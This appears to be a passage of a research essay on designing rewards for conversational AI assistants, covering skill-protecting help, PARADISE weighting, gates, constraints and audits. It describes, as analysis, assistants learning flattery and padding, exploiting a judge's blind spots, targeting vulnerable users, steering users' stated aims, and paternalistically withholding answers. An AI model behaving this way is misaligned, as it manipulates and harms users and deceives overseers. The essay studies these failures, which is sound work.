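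The researchers suggest that contests that ban AI select for people who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising. Nobody assigned these users to practise with AI, and elite programmers differ from others in many ways, but the study suggests that the same tool can help one person and hold back another. A conversation-level reward would have trouble telling these two people apart, because both may leave with the same working program.

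*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody knows how common each outcome is. Experiments can test what people learn but involve few people, while companies' usage data covers vast numbers of people but records how they use their existing skills, not whether they are gaining new ones. The paper stresses that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

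### Support that fades

Teachers and driving instructors handle this problem by helping less as the learner improves, which EDUARDO's tutor had no incentive to do. Researchers who study shared control, in which a person and a computer operate a machine together, have built assistants that withdraw their help too.

Bragg and Brunskill (2019), in *Fake It till You Make It*, proposed help that works alongside learning and tested it on tasks including flight control. The method compares the learner's action with the best one:

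$$\Delta Q(s)=Q^*(s,a_{\mathrm{expert}})-Q^*(s,a_{\mathrm{student}})$$

*Q\** is the total reward to expect after taking an action in situation *s* and acting perfectly from then on. If the learner's action has a lower *Q\** than the expert's, but the gap is below a threshold, the assistant lets it stand. Above the threshold, the assistant may substitute the expert's action, and it does so more often for larger gaps. Learners therefore experience the results of their small mistakes but not of most disastrous ones. The help fades without a schedule, because better learners make fewer serious mistakes. An assistant that worked this way on a letter would correct a wrong date but leave a clumsy sentence for the writer to notice.

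This requires knowing how good every action is, which is possible in a flight simulator but not for most letters. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, estimate something easier, which is how much difference help would make from the learner's current position:

$$\phi(s)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{with help}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{alone}]$$

*R* is the result on the task. A situation is too easy to teach much if the learner would do well either way, and too hard if they would fail either way. The method steers learners towards situations with a large difference and reduces its help there. It scales φ to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the usual level of help by 1 − φ. For example, if the usual level is 0.1, a situation with φ at 0.8 gets 0.02.

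The researchers first taught simulated students to land a spacecraft. EDUARDO's student had fixed abilities, but these students updated their own policies from practice, so the researchers could measure how well they landed alone after 300 attempts. Students who had practised with this method landed more successfully than those given any of the other kinds of help or none. They also crashed far less during training than students who practised alone.

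Srivastava and colleagues then tested the method on 60 people, who practised parallel parking and racing in a driving simulator. People's unaided driving improved up to seven times as much as it did with ordinary shared control, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. The sevenfold figure is the best case, and ordinary shared control is easy to beat if people learn little from it. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which help improved performance at the time and also led to a larger gain afterwards than another kind of help. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) describes a related idea, a car that assists with steering until the driver is good at it and then moves on to harder manoeuvres.

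A conversation usually doesn't give the immediate, exact feedback that parking does. To calculate φ for someone writing a report, an assistant would need to know how well they write reports alone, so it would have to let them try.

### Rewarding what people can do later

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put later ability directly into a reward. Their participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited an invented person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, the system could give no help, give an explanation only, recommend an answer with an explanation, or offer the recommendation on request. The reward was

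$$r=(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda d$$

where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and *d* is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without help. With λ at 0.5, a kind of help that produced a right answer now and a wrong one later would earn 0.5.

The researchers first collected answers from 142 people who received the different kinds of help at random, then used those records to learn the best choices. Learning from old records, called *offline* reinforcement learning, suits delayed rewards because the later answers are already in the data, so the developer can attribute them to the earlier help on the same concept. The researchers trained one system for accuracy, with λ at 0, and another for learning, with λ at 1, and made separate versions for people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't.

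Training for accuracy worked in both experiments, which had 316 and 964 participants. In the first, people who enjoy hard thinking answered 75% of questions correctly with the system trained this way, compared with 59% on their own. The AI's recommendations were correct 71% of the time. The system had an unrealistic advantage, though, because it had access to which of the AI's recommendations were wrong and often gave no help on those questions.

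Training for learning mostly failed. People using the system trained for learning did better on the later questions than those using the accuracy system only in the first experiment, and only if they didn't enjoy hard thinking. Even those people didn't reliably learn more than people who got a recommendation and explanation every time. Buçinca and colleagues blame the lack of any kind of help that dependably teaches, and a weak signal, since each person answered only six test questions after the help, two for each concept. Their result suggests that rewarding later ability isn't enough unless the assistant can do something that improves it. A language model can choose from many more actions than the four in this study, but it would also need much more data to find the useful ones.

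### Rewarding the user's power to choose

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an assistant for *empowerment*, which is close to the freedom of choice that none of the five candidate rewards measures directly. An older definition, which they start from, measures how far someone's next *n* actions can influence the situation they end up in:

$$\max_{p(a^n\mid s_t)} I(a^n;\,s_{t+n}\mid s_t)$$

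*a^n* is a sequence of *n* actions, *s_t* is the situation now and *s_{t+n}* is the situation afterwards. *I*, the mutual information, measures how much you learn about where the person will end up from knowing the actions. For a machine with buttons, *I* is zero if every button does the same thing and one bit if two buttons lead to two different results. The measure doesn't depend on what the person wants, so an assistant could increase it without guessing their goal.

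Calculating this for real work is impractical, so Ellis and colleagues use a shortcut in programming. People have little influence while they type predictable code, and much more when they reach a decision. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop. For training, the researchers took programs that people had written, used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was, and kept the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.65, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.26, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

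In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. Part of the difference arises because short, predictable suggestions are more likely to be right, but the method was designed to leave the uncertain part to the user. Simulated programmers also solved more problems with it.

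Nobody tested whether the 18 people programmed better afterwards. The method leaves decisions about the current program to the user, but the typing it takes over might be useful practice for a beginner. It considers only the user's next decision. A reward for empowerment over months would count new skills, because someone who can write a program alone has more influence over what happens when the assistant is unavailable.

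### Testing people days later

A developer who wanted to train on longer-term effects could give a simulated user ten conversations instead of one, let it learn in between, and then test it without the assistant. Srivastava and colleagues' simulated pilots are a simple version of this. To do the same for conversations, the developer would have to decide how quickly the user learns and forgets, and those assumptions would largely determine what the assistant learned. In Noti and Donahue's model, the best help depends on the person's willingness and ability to learn, so training with a simulated user who learns too easily would teach the assistant to coach people who gain nothing from it. The developer would also have to simulate ten conversations for each reward and divide credit for one test score among them.

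Delayed tests of real people avoid these assumptions but are hard to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to change platforms and use screen recordings to prevent this. METR had a similar problem with programmers who held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. An ordinary user has even less reason to take a test alone a week after a conversation, and those who agreed would probably be the most interested in learning. Developers could more realistically test a few hundred paid volunteers before a release than collect a delayed score for every conversation.

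### The argument for protecting users' skills

Liu and colleagues argue that AI should optimize for people's long-term ability and autonomy. A good mentor, they point out, eventually notices that a student has stopped learning and changes how they help. Their case depends on four claims:

1. An assistant that does the work can leave people less able to do it alone.
2. Those people lose something that they need or value.
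3. When asking for help, people often fail to take that loss into account.
4. An assistant can help in a way that protects the skill, at a cost the user would accept.

If all four hold, an assistant trained only on the current conversation will give people help they would reject if they considered the consequences.

The trials support the claim about ability, though most of the evidence covers periods of less than an hour. People may value ability even when they don't need it. Buçinca and colleagues cite a theory of motivation that treats competence as one of three basic psychological needs that affect people's performance and well-being at work.

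The evidence on whether people notice the loss is mixed. The students in Bastani and colleagues' study misjudged their learning. But in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), developers who liked learning faster with AI also worried about overreliance (94 people), gaps in their knowledge (88) and weaker problem-solving (87). People can know about a risk in general and still ignore it when a deadline is near.

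The hint-giving tutor and the driving experiment suggest that help can protect skill, but Buçinca and colleagues' results show that doing so is hard. There are also four objections to training an assistant to protect skill, even if it can.

Many people ask for help because they don't want the skill. If 15 minutes of coaching saves someone 3 minutes on a tax form they fill in once a year, they need five years to recover the time, and most people would rather have the completed form. Delegating one skill can also free time to learn another. When Shen and Tamkin found that participants were struggling with basic Python, they supplied syntax hints so that people could spend their time learning Trio. A reward that penalized every loss of skill would have discouraged those hints. The argument therefore applies only to skills the user wants or will need, which the assistant can't always infer from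 the request.

**Permanent access.** If AI is always available, a test without it may be as irrelevant as a test of long division without a calculator. Liu and colleagues reply that people who never learn basics such as fractions can't go on to more advanced skills such as algebra. This is convincing for schoolchildren, but less so for an adult who needs a spreadsheet formula. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani raises a different worry, that people who rely on these tools won't acquire the skills they need to use them well. Testing that would require giving people harder problems and letting them keep the AI. The trials on maths, Trio and fractions all took the AI away, so they can't show whether she is right.

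Even users who will always have access to an AI need to be able to tell when it is wrong. This is Shen and Tamkin's main concern, because people who supervise AI-written code need to understand it and find its errors, and the group that used AI in their study fell furthest behind in debugging. They care less about whether people remember exact syntax, so their argument supports protecting only some of a programmer's skills. The argument is weaker where a program can do the checking, as unit tests partly can, or where a mistake would do little harm. It is strongest for people who must answer for the result, such as an engineer who approves the code for a medical device.

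Withholding an answer for the user's own good is paternalistic, because it overrides an adult's decision about how to spend their time. Schools have some authority to do this and students expect it, so GPT Tutor's hints are easier to justify than the same behaviour in a general assistant. A less intrusive approach is to give the answer and offer to explain it. Two of Shen and Tamkin's participants got the complete code first, asked about it afterwards and had the highest scores in the AI group. EDUARDO's rules would have penalized the assistant in those conversations for giving away the solution.

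Offering an explanation respects the user's choice, but it may not change much. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most people with AI asked it directly for answers, and the researchers expect gentle measures aimed at users to help only a little, because the temptation remains. The more firmly an assistant protects a skill, the harder it is to justify doing so without the user's agreement. To get that agreement, an assistant could ask once what the user wants to be able to do alone, and coach them only on those things. The bookkeeper might choose spreadsheet formulas, and the couple planning a wedding would probably choose nothing.

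## How should several measures be combined?

Researchers faced this question long before language models, when they built telephone systems that gave out train times or read people their email. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, considered satisfaction, task completion and the user's effort as rewards for an email system, and concluded that none was enough alone. For example, making callers confirm everything lowers their satisfaction without necessarily completing more tasks, and a satisfied caller may still have missed the message they needed.

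### Fitting the weights to satisfaction

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to combine such measures:

$$P=a\,z(\kappa)-\big(w_1\,z(c_1)+w_2\,z(c_2)+\dots\big)$$

*P* is the system's performance, κ measures task success, and each *c_i* is a cost, such as the number of turns or repairs. κ is the share of details, such as the departure city and time, that the caller and the system got right, corrected for chance. If they got 79.5% right and chance would give 7.9%, κ is 0.78. As in Imai and colleagues' productivity formula, *z* standardizes each measure so that a number of turns and a success rate are on the same scale. The weights *a* and *w_i* set how much each measure counts.

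Imai and colleagues gave quality and cost equal weight, but in PARADISE, users rate their satisfaction after each conversation, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict their ratings. The developer can then stop the survey and calculate the score from the other measures, which makes the formula convenient as a training reward.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented ratings from 16 users of two train-timetable systems. System A asked callers to confirm each detail, and averaged 0.83 on task success (κ) and 27 repair utterances. System B checked less, and averaged 0.66 on task success and 10 repair utterances. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a penalty of 0.78, so B scored 0.44 and A scored −0.44. B scored higher despite being less accurate because the invented users minded repairs about twice as much as failures.

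Satisfaction therefore determines what every other measure is worth, including verified success. If users don't notice a certain kind of failure, the regression gives it no weight. Walker's reward for the email system, ELVIS, shows how this can happen:

$$0.27\,\text{Completed}+0.54\,\text{Understood}-0.09\,\text{Interrupted}+0.15\,\text{Rejected}$$

"Completed" is whether the caller believed they had finished the task, and "Understood" is how well ELVIS recognized their speech. The other two measures are how often callers interrupted and how often ELVIS replied that it hadn't understood. Walker trained ELVIS on 219 calls scored with this formula. Six new callers were then more satisfied than the earlier callers.

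Callers had written down the information they found, so Walker could have checked whether it was right. She instead used whether callers believed they had succeeded, because earlier work had found that this predicted satisfaction better. A caller who confidently wrote down the wrong meeting time would therefore count as a success. The formula's last weight is positive, so training on the formula would also reward ELVIS for failing to understand people, even though the positive weight is probably a side effect of the regression. The recognition score already reflects those failures, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) warn in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* that weights become unstable when measures overlap heavily.

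Hajdinjak and Mihelič fitted the formula to two versions of a weather information system, used by 76 and 68 people. In the first version, answers that the system had no data on what the caller wanted lowered satisfaction most, with a weight of −0.69. Training on that weight would discourage an honest answer, much as simulated users' ratings penalized Williams and colleagues' assistant for reporting a booking error. In the second version, the same measure had no significant effect, and the two formulas had no measures in common. Weights that fit one version of a system may therefore be wrong for the next. This is a particular problem in training, which keeps changing the system. Walker and colleagues also caution against applying fitted weights to other systems or tasks.

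The weights can be fitted to outcomes other than satisfaction, such as learning. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2006), in *Modelling User Satisfaction and Student Learning in a Spoken Dialogue Tutoring System*, fitted formulas to two groups of students who had discussed physics problems with a computer tutor, then tested each formula on the other group. The satisfaction formulas explained 0.1% and 1.8% of the variation in the other group's ratings, while the learning formulas explained 64% and 47% of the variation in test scores after the tutoring. The learning formulas did well partly because they included each student's score before the tutoring. The share of correct answers also helped predict learning, but using it as a reward would favour easy questions, as Scarlatos and colleagues' predictor did.

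### Four conversations

This invented example shows how the rewards differ. Four assistants receive the same request for help with a spreadsheet that calculates sales commissions. Assistant A guesses what the user wants, B asks one question first, C flatters the user and pads its replies, and D coaches the user through building the spreadsheet. The last column shows the share of similar problems that the user can solve alone a week later.

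| Assistant | Task success | Tokens the user writes | Tokens the user reads | Turns | Rating | Later unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guesses | 0.6 | 40 | 600 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| B: asks once | 1.0 | 70 | 400 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| C: flatters and pads | 1.0 | 200 | 2,400 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| D: coaches | 0.9 | 260 | 900 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

A reward for task success is the same for B and C. Rewards for the rating or for length are highest for C, and a reward for the later score is highest for D. If a developer used these ratings to choose weights, as PARADISE does, padding would look like a benefit, because the ratings correlate at 0.82 with the number of tokens the user reads and at −0.49 with the later score. Four conversations are far too few for a real regression, but a larger collection with the same pattern would give the same result.

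### Weighted sums

The simplest alternative is for the developer to choose the weights. Using Imai and colleagues' measure of effort, one possible reward is

$$R=\text{success}-\frac{\text{user tokens}+0.5\times\text{assistant tokens}}{2000}+v\times\text{unaided score}$$

The table shows this reward for three values of *v*. The last row divides success by effort, measured in thousands of tokens, instead of subtracting effort from success.

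| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0 | 0.43 | **0.865** | 0.30 | 0.545 |
| *v* = 0.5 | 0.53 | **0.965** | 0.40 | 0.895 |
| *v* = 1 | 0.63 | 1.065 | 0.50 | **1.245** |
| Success divided by effort | 1.76 | **3.70** | 0.71 | 1.27 |

With no weight on later ability, B clearly scores highest. D overtakes B once *v*, the weight on later ability, exceeds 0.64, because D's user gains 0.5 on the later score but loses 0.32 in success and effort. The threshold also depends on the weight on effort. If 1,000 tokens of effort, rather than 2,000, cancelled out a successful result, *v* would have to exceed 1.08. The conversations don't determine the right weights, so the developer has to decide how to weigh a finished spreadsheet against the reading it takes, and how to weigh each of these against a skill the user still has a week later.

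A sum of measures can protect against a bad one if the other terms counteract it. If the reward were only task success plus the rating, C would beat B at any weight, because their success is equal and C's rating is higher. With the effort penalty included, C would win only if the rating's weight exceeded 3.8. But this protection depends on the weights. Meta's version with a weight of 0.3 on predicted hearts got more hearts and became less helpful, although helpfulness had more than twice that weight.

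Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, propose dividing reward by cost. They tested this on 467 conversations between people and nine chatbots that recommend films. Ranking the chatbots by accepted recommendations per turn had a rank correlation of 0.78 with ranking them by users' satisfaction. The correlation was 0.67 for success alone and 0.07 for a common measure of whether the top recommendation matches a known answer. They chose their measure for its agreement with satisfaction, so its value, like that of PARADISE, depends on how good a standard satisfaction is.

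A ratio also favours very short conversations. In the table, the guessing assistant ranks above the coach by ratio but below it by subtraction. An assistant that was right one time in five but required only 40 tokens of effort from the user would have a ratio of 5.0, higher than all four in the table. Subtraction would give it 0.18.

GRPO, which compares conversations with the same opening, makes the effect of the weights harder to control. *GDPO* (2026) describes a case with two conversations and two pass-or-fail measures, where one conversation fails both. If the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and 1 in either case. Training therefore pushes no harder towards a conversation that passes both measures than towards one that passes only one. In one experiment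 with GRPO, the score for correctness began to fall after about 400 training steps. *Decomposer* (2026), a project that trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that the measure that varies most can dominate the sum, whatever weights the developer intended.

GDPO standardizes each measure within the group before adding them up. In the example above, a conversation that passes both measures then gets 2 and one that passes only one gets 1. But standardizing hides the size of a difference. The four spreadsheet users' later scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If D's user had scored only 0.22, the standardized values would be the same. D would get as much credit for teaching almost nothing as for teaching a great deal, and with noisy tests the credit would often go to whichever conversation scored highest by chance. Similarly, CToM's tiny effort penalty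 could shorten conversations because GRPO magnified it whenever the task scores tied.

Sums work best for measures that people would trade against each other, such as a little more reading for a slightly better result. They work badly when a measure covers something that should not be given up for any amount of benefit. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, points out that when safety is one of five standardized measures, a conversation with a safety violation can still earn a positive advantage by scoring well on the other four.

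### Gates

A reward gate prevents this trade. Under EDUARDO's gates, for example, a tutor that gave away the solution got a reward of −0.2 no matter how much the student had gained. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to individual steps in software tasks. If the program can't parse the model's command, it skips the rewards for choosing and calling a tool.

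In the spreadsheet example, a gate might require a success score of at least 0.8 and no false praise. A fails the first condition and C fails the second. B and D both pass, so the developer still needs another reward to rank them.

Gates can still work when the judge makes random mistakes. Suppose a conversation's reward is its user rating if it passes and −0.2 if it fails. If the judge misses C's flattery one time in five, C's reward is 0.95 in those cases and −0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.03. B's reward is always 0.80. C would average more than B only if the judge missed its flattery more than 87% of the time. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the judge never recognizes one style of flattery, training can teach the model to use that style every time.

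A threshold also means that the assistant earns nothing for improvements below it. With the gate at 0.8, a spreadsheet that scores 0.79 earns the same as one that scores 0. Early in training, every conversation in a group may fail. They then all receive the same reward, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the assistant learns nothing from them. A developer could start with a lower threshold and raise it later. Gates suit failures that a judge can recognize reliably and that a capable assistant can avoid in most conversations.

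### Constraints

A gate applies to each conversation separately, while a constraint limits an average over many. The developer could maximize task success while keeping the user's average effort, *C*, below a limit *c*. A common way to train on this is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[S]-\mu\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-c\big)$$

where *S* is task success and μ is a penalty that the training program adjusts. If the average effort is above the limit, the program raises μ, and if it is below the limit, the program lowers μ towards zero. At any moment, the assistant trains on an ordinary weighted sum, but the developer sets a limit instead of a price. It is easier to decide that people should read no more than 400 words on average than to decide how many words a correct answer is worth.

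Constraints can also protect something the current assistant already does well. A developer could reward users' reactions only if helpfulness falls by no more than 2% from the previous version. Neither of Meta's two versions trained on hearts would have met that condition.

An average can hide a minority of users who are badly served. In the spreadsheet example, B's effort is 0.135 and C's is 0.70. An assistant that behaved like B with nine users and like C with the tenth would average 0.19, within a limit of 0.4, while the tenth user read 2,400 tokens of padding. The consequences could be worse for safety. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to target vulnerable users when they made up 2% of all users, so a rule allowing harmful advice in 2% of conversations would have permitted it to harm every one of them. Separate limits for each group would help only if the developer knew which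 users belonged to which group.

The limit also has to be achievable. If nobody can explain a commission spreadsheet in 50 tokens, then with a limit of 50, μ will keep rising until effort outweighs everything else in the reward, and the assistant will learn to say almost nothing.

### Measures kept for auditing

A developer can also leave a measure out of the reward and use it to check the result of training. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* did this with NJFun, an early system that helped people find things to do in New Jersey. It trained NJFun on a reward of 1 for a completed task and −1 otherwise, and recorded several other measures.

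*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) reports that the completion rate rose from 52% to 64%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Speech recognition also improved, while users' ratings didn't change significantly. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on each person's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on their first two, a difference the overall average hid. The fall could be due to chance, but it suggests that the reward may have tuned NJFun to experienced users.

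Such checks are still uncommon. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that researchers mostly evaluate agents on task success, which is also what they usually train them on.

An audit is most useful when it can detect something the reward misses. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o could not do this. In the spreadsheet example, a developer who trained on success minus effort would end up with an assistant like B. Auditing users' later unaided scores would reveal that they had learned little. But the audit wouldn't improve the assistant, and the developer would still have to decide whether those users had wanted to learn.

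Audits also become less reliable with use. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest audit score. Noise alone will put the winner's score, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above its true level. If the developer repeats this with every release, the audit acts as a slow form of training and starts to favor versions that exploit its weaknesses. Using one audit to choose between versions and another for a final check delays this.

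### Letting the user's aim choose the reward

B and D are good assistants for different people. Someone who needs the commissions paid by noon wants B, while a trainee who will build these spreadsheets every month may want D. A single value of *v* can't suit them both. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes a similar limitation in PARADISE, which could not distinguish between groups of users in experiments. Bernard and Balog call for weights that adjust during use.

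A developer could set *v* to 0 for people who want the task done and 1 for people who want to learn. In training, each simulated user would have one of these aims, hidden from the assistant, as well as a hidden goal. Because the reward would depend on the aim, the assistant would get a higher reward by finding out what the person wanted.

With these values, coaching someone who only wants the spreadsheet loses 0.32, and handing the spreadsheet to someone who wants to learn loses 0.18. An assistant that can't ask should therefore coach only if it thinks the user is more than 64% likely to want to learn. If it can ask, it usually should. A 20-token question with a 10-token answer loses 0.01, while knowing the right aim is worth 0.09 on average when the two are equally likely. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the user wants to learn is between about 6% and 97%. These figures assume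 that people answer accurately and aren't irritated by being asked every time.

An assistant can misread a user's aim in several ways. "Show me how to calculate the commission" may be a request for a lesson or just for the formula. A user may also have different aims for different parts of a conversation, such as a trainee who wants to learn the formulas but has no interest in formatting the table. Aims can change too. Someone who begins by wanting to understand may run out of time and need the finished file, and an assistant that keeps coaching then is following an aim the user has given up.

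The reward could also encourage the assistant to misread people. If the assistant's own judgment of a person's aim selected the reward, the coaching conversation would earn 1.245 when labelled as learning and 0.545 when labelled as getting the task done. The assistant would gain 0.7 from the label alone, and could learn to steer people into saying they wanted a lesson. The aim therefore has to come from a source the assistant can't influence, such as the hidden instructions in a simulation or a setting that real people choose before the conversation starts.

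Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, gave people a setting of this kind, though it controlled how the system talked, not its goal. Twenty people each made four calls to TOOT, a train-timetable service. Half of them could say "change strategy" at any time and choose, for example, whether TOOT asked for one detail at a time or let them speak freely. This group found the right train in 80% of calls, compared with 55% for the other group, and was more satisfied.

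However, people used the option more often when TOOT's starting settings led to more misunderstandings. They changed its behaviour in 11 of 20 calls when it began with open questions and no confirmation, compared with 6 of 20 when it began with careful, step-by-step questions. A caller whose train request TOOT keeps getting wrong has an obvious reason to change the setting. Someone who leaves every conversation with a working spreadsheet has no similar sign that they aren't learning, so they may never change a setting that they would want to change if they knew.
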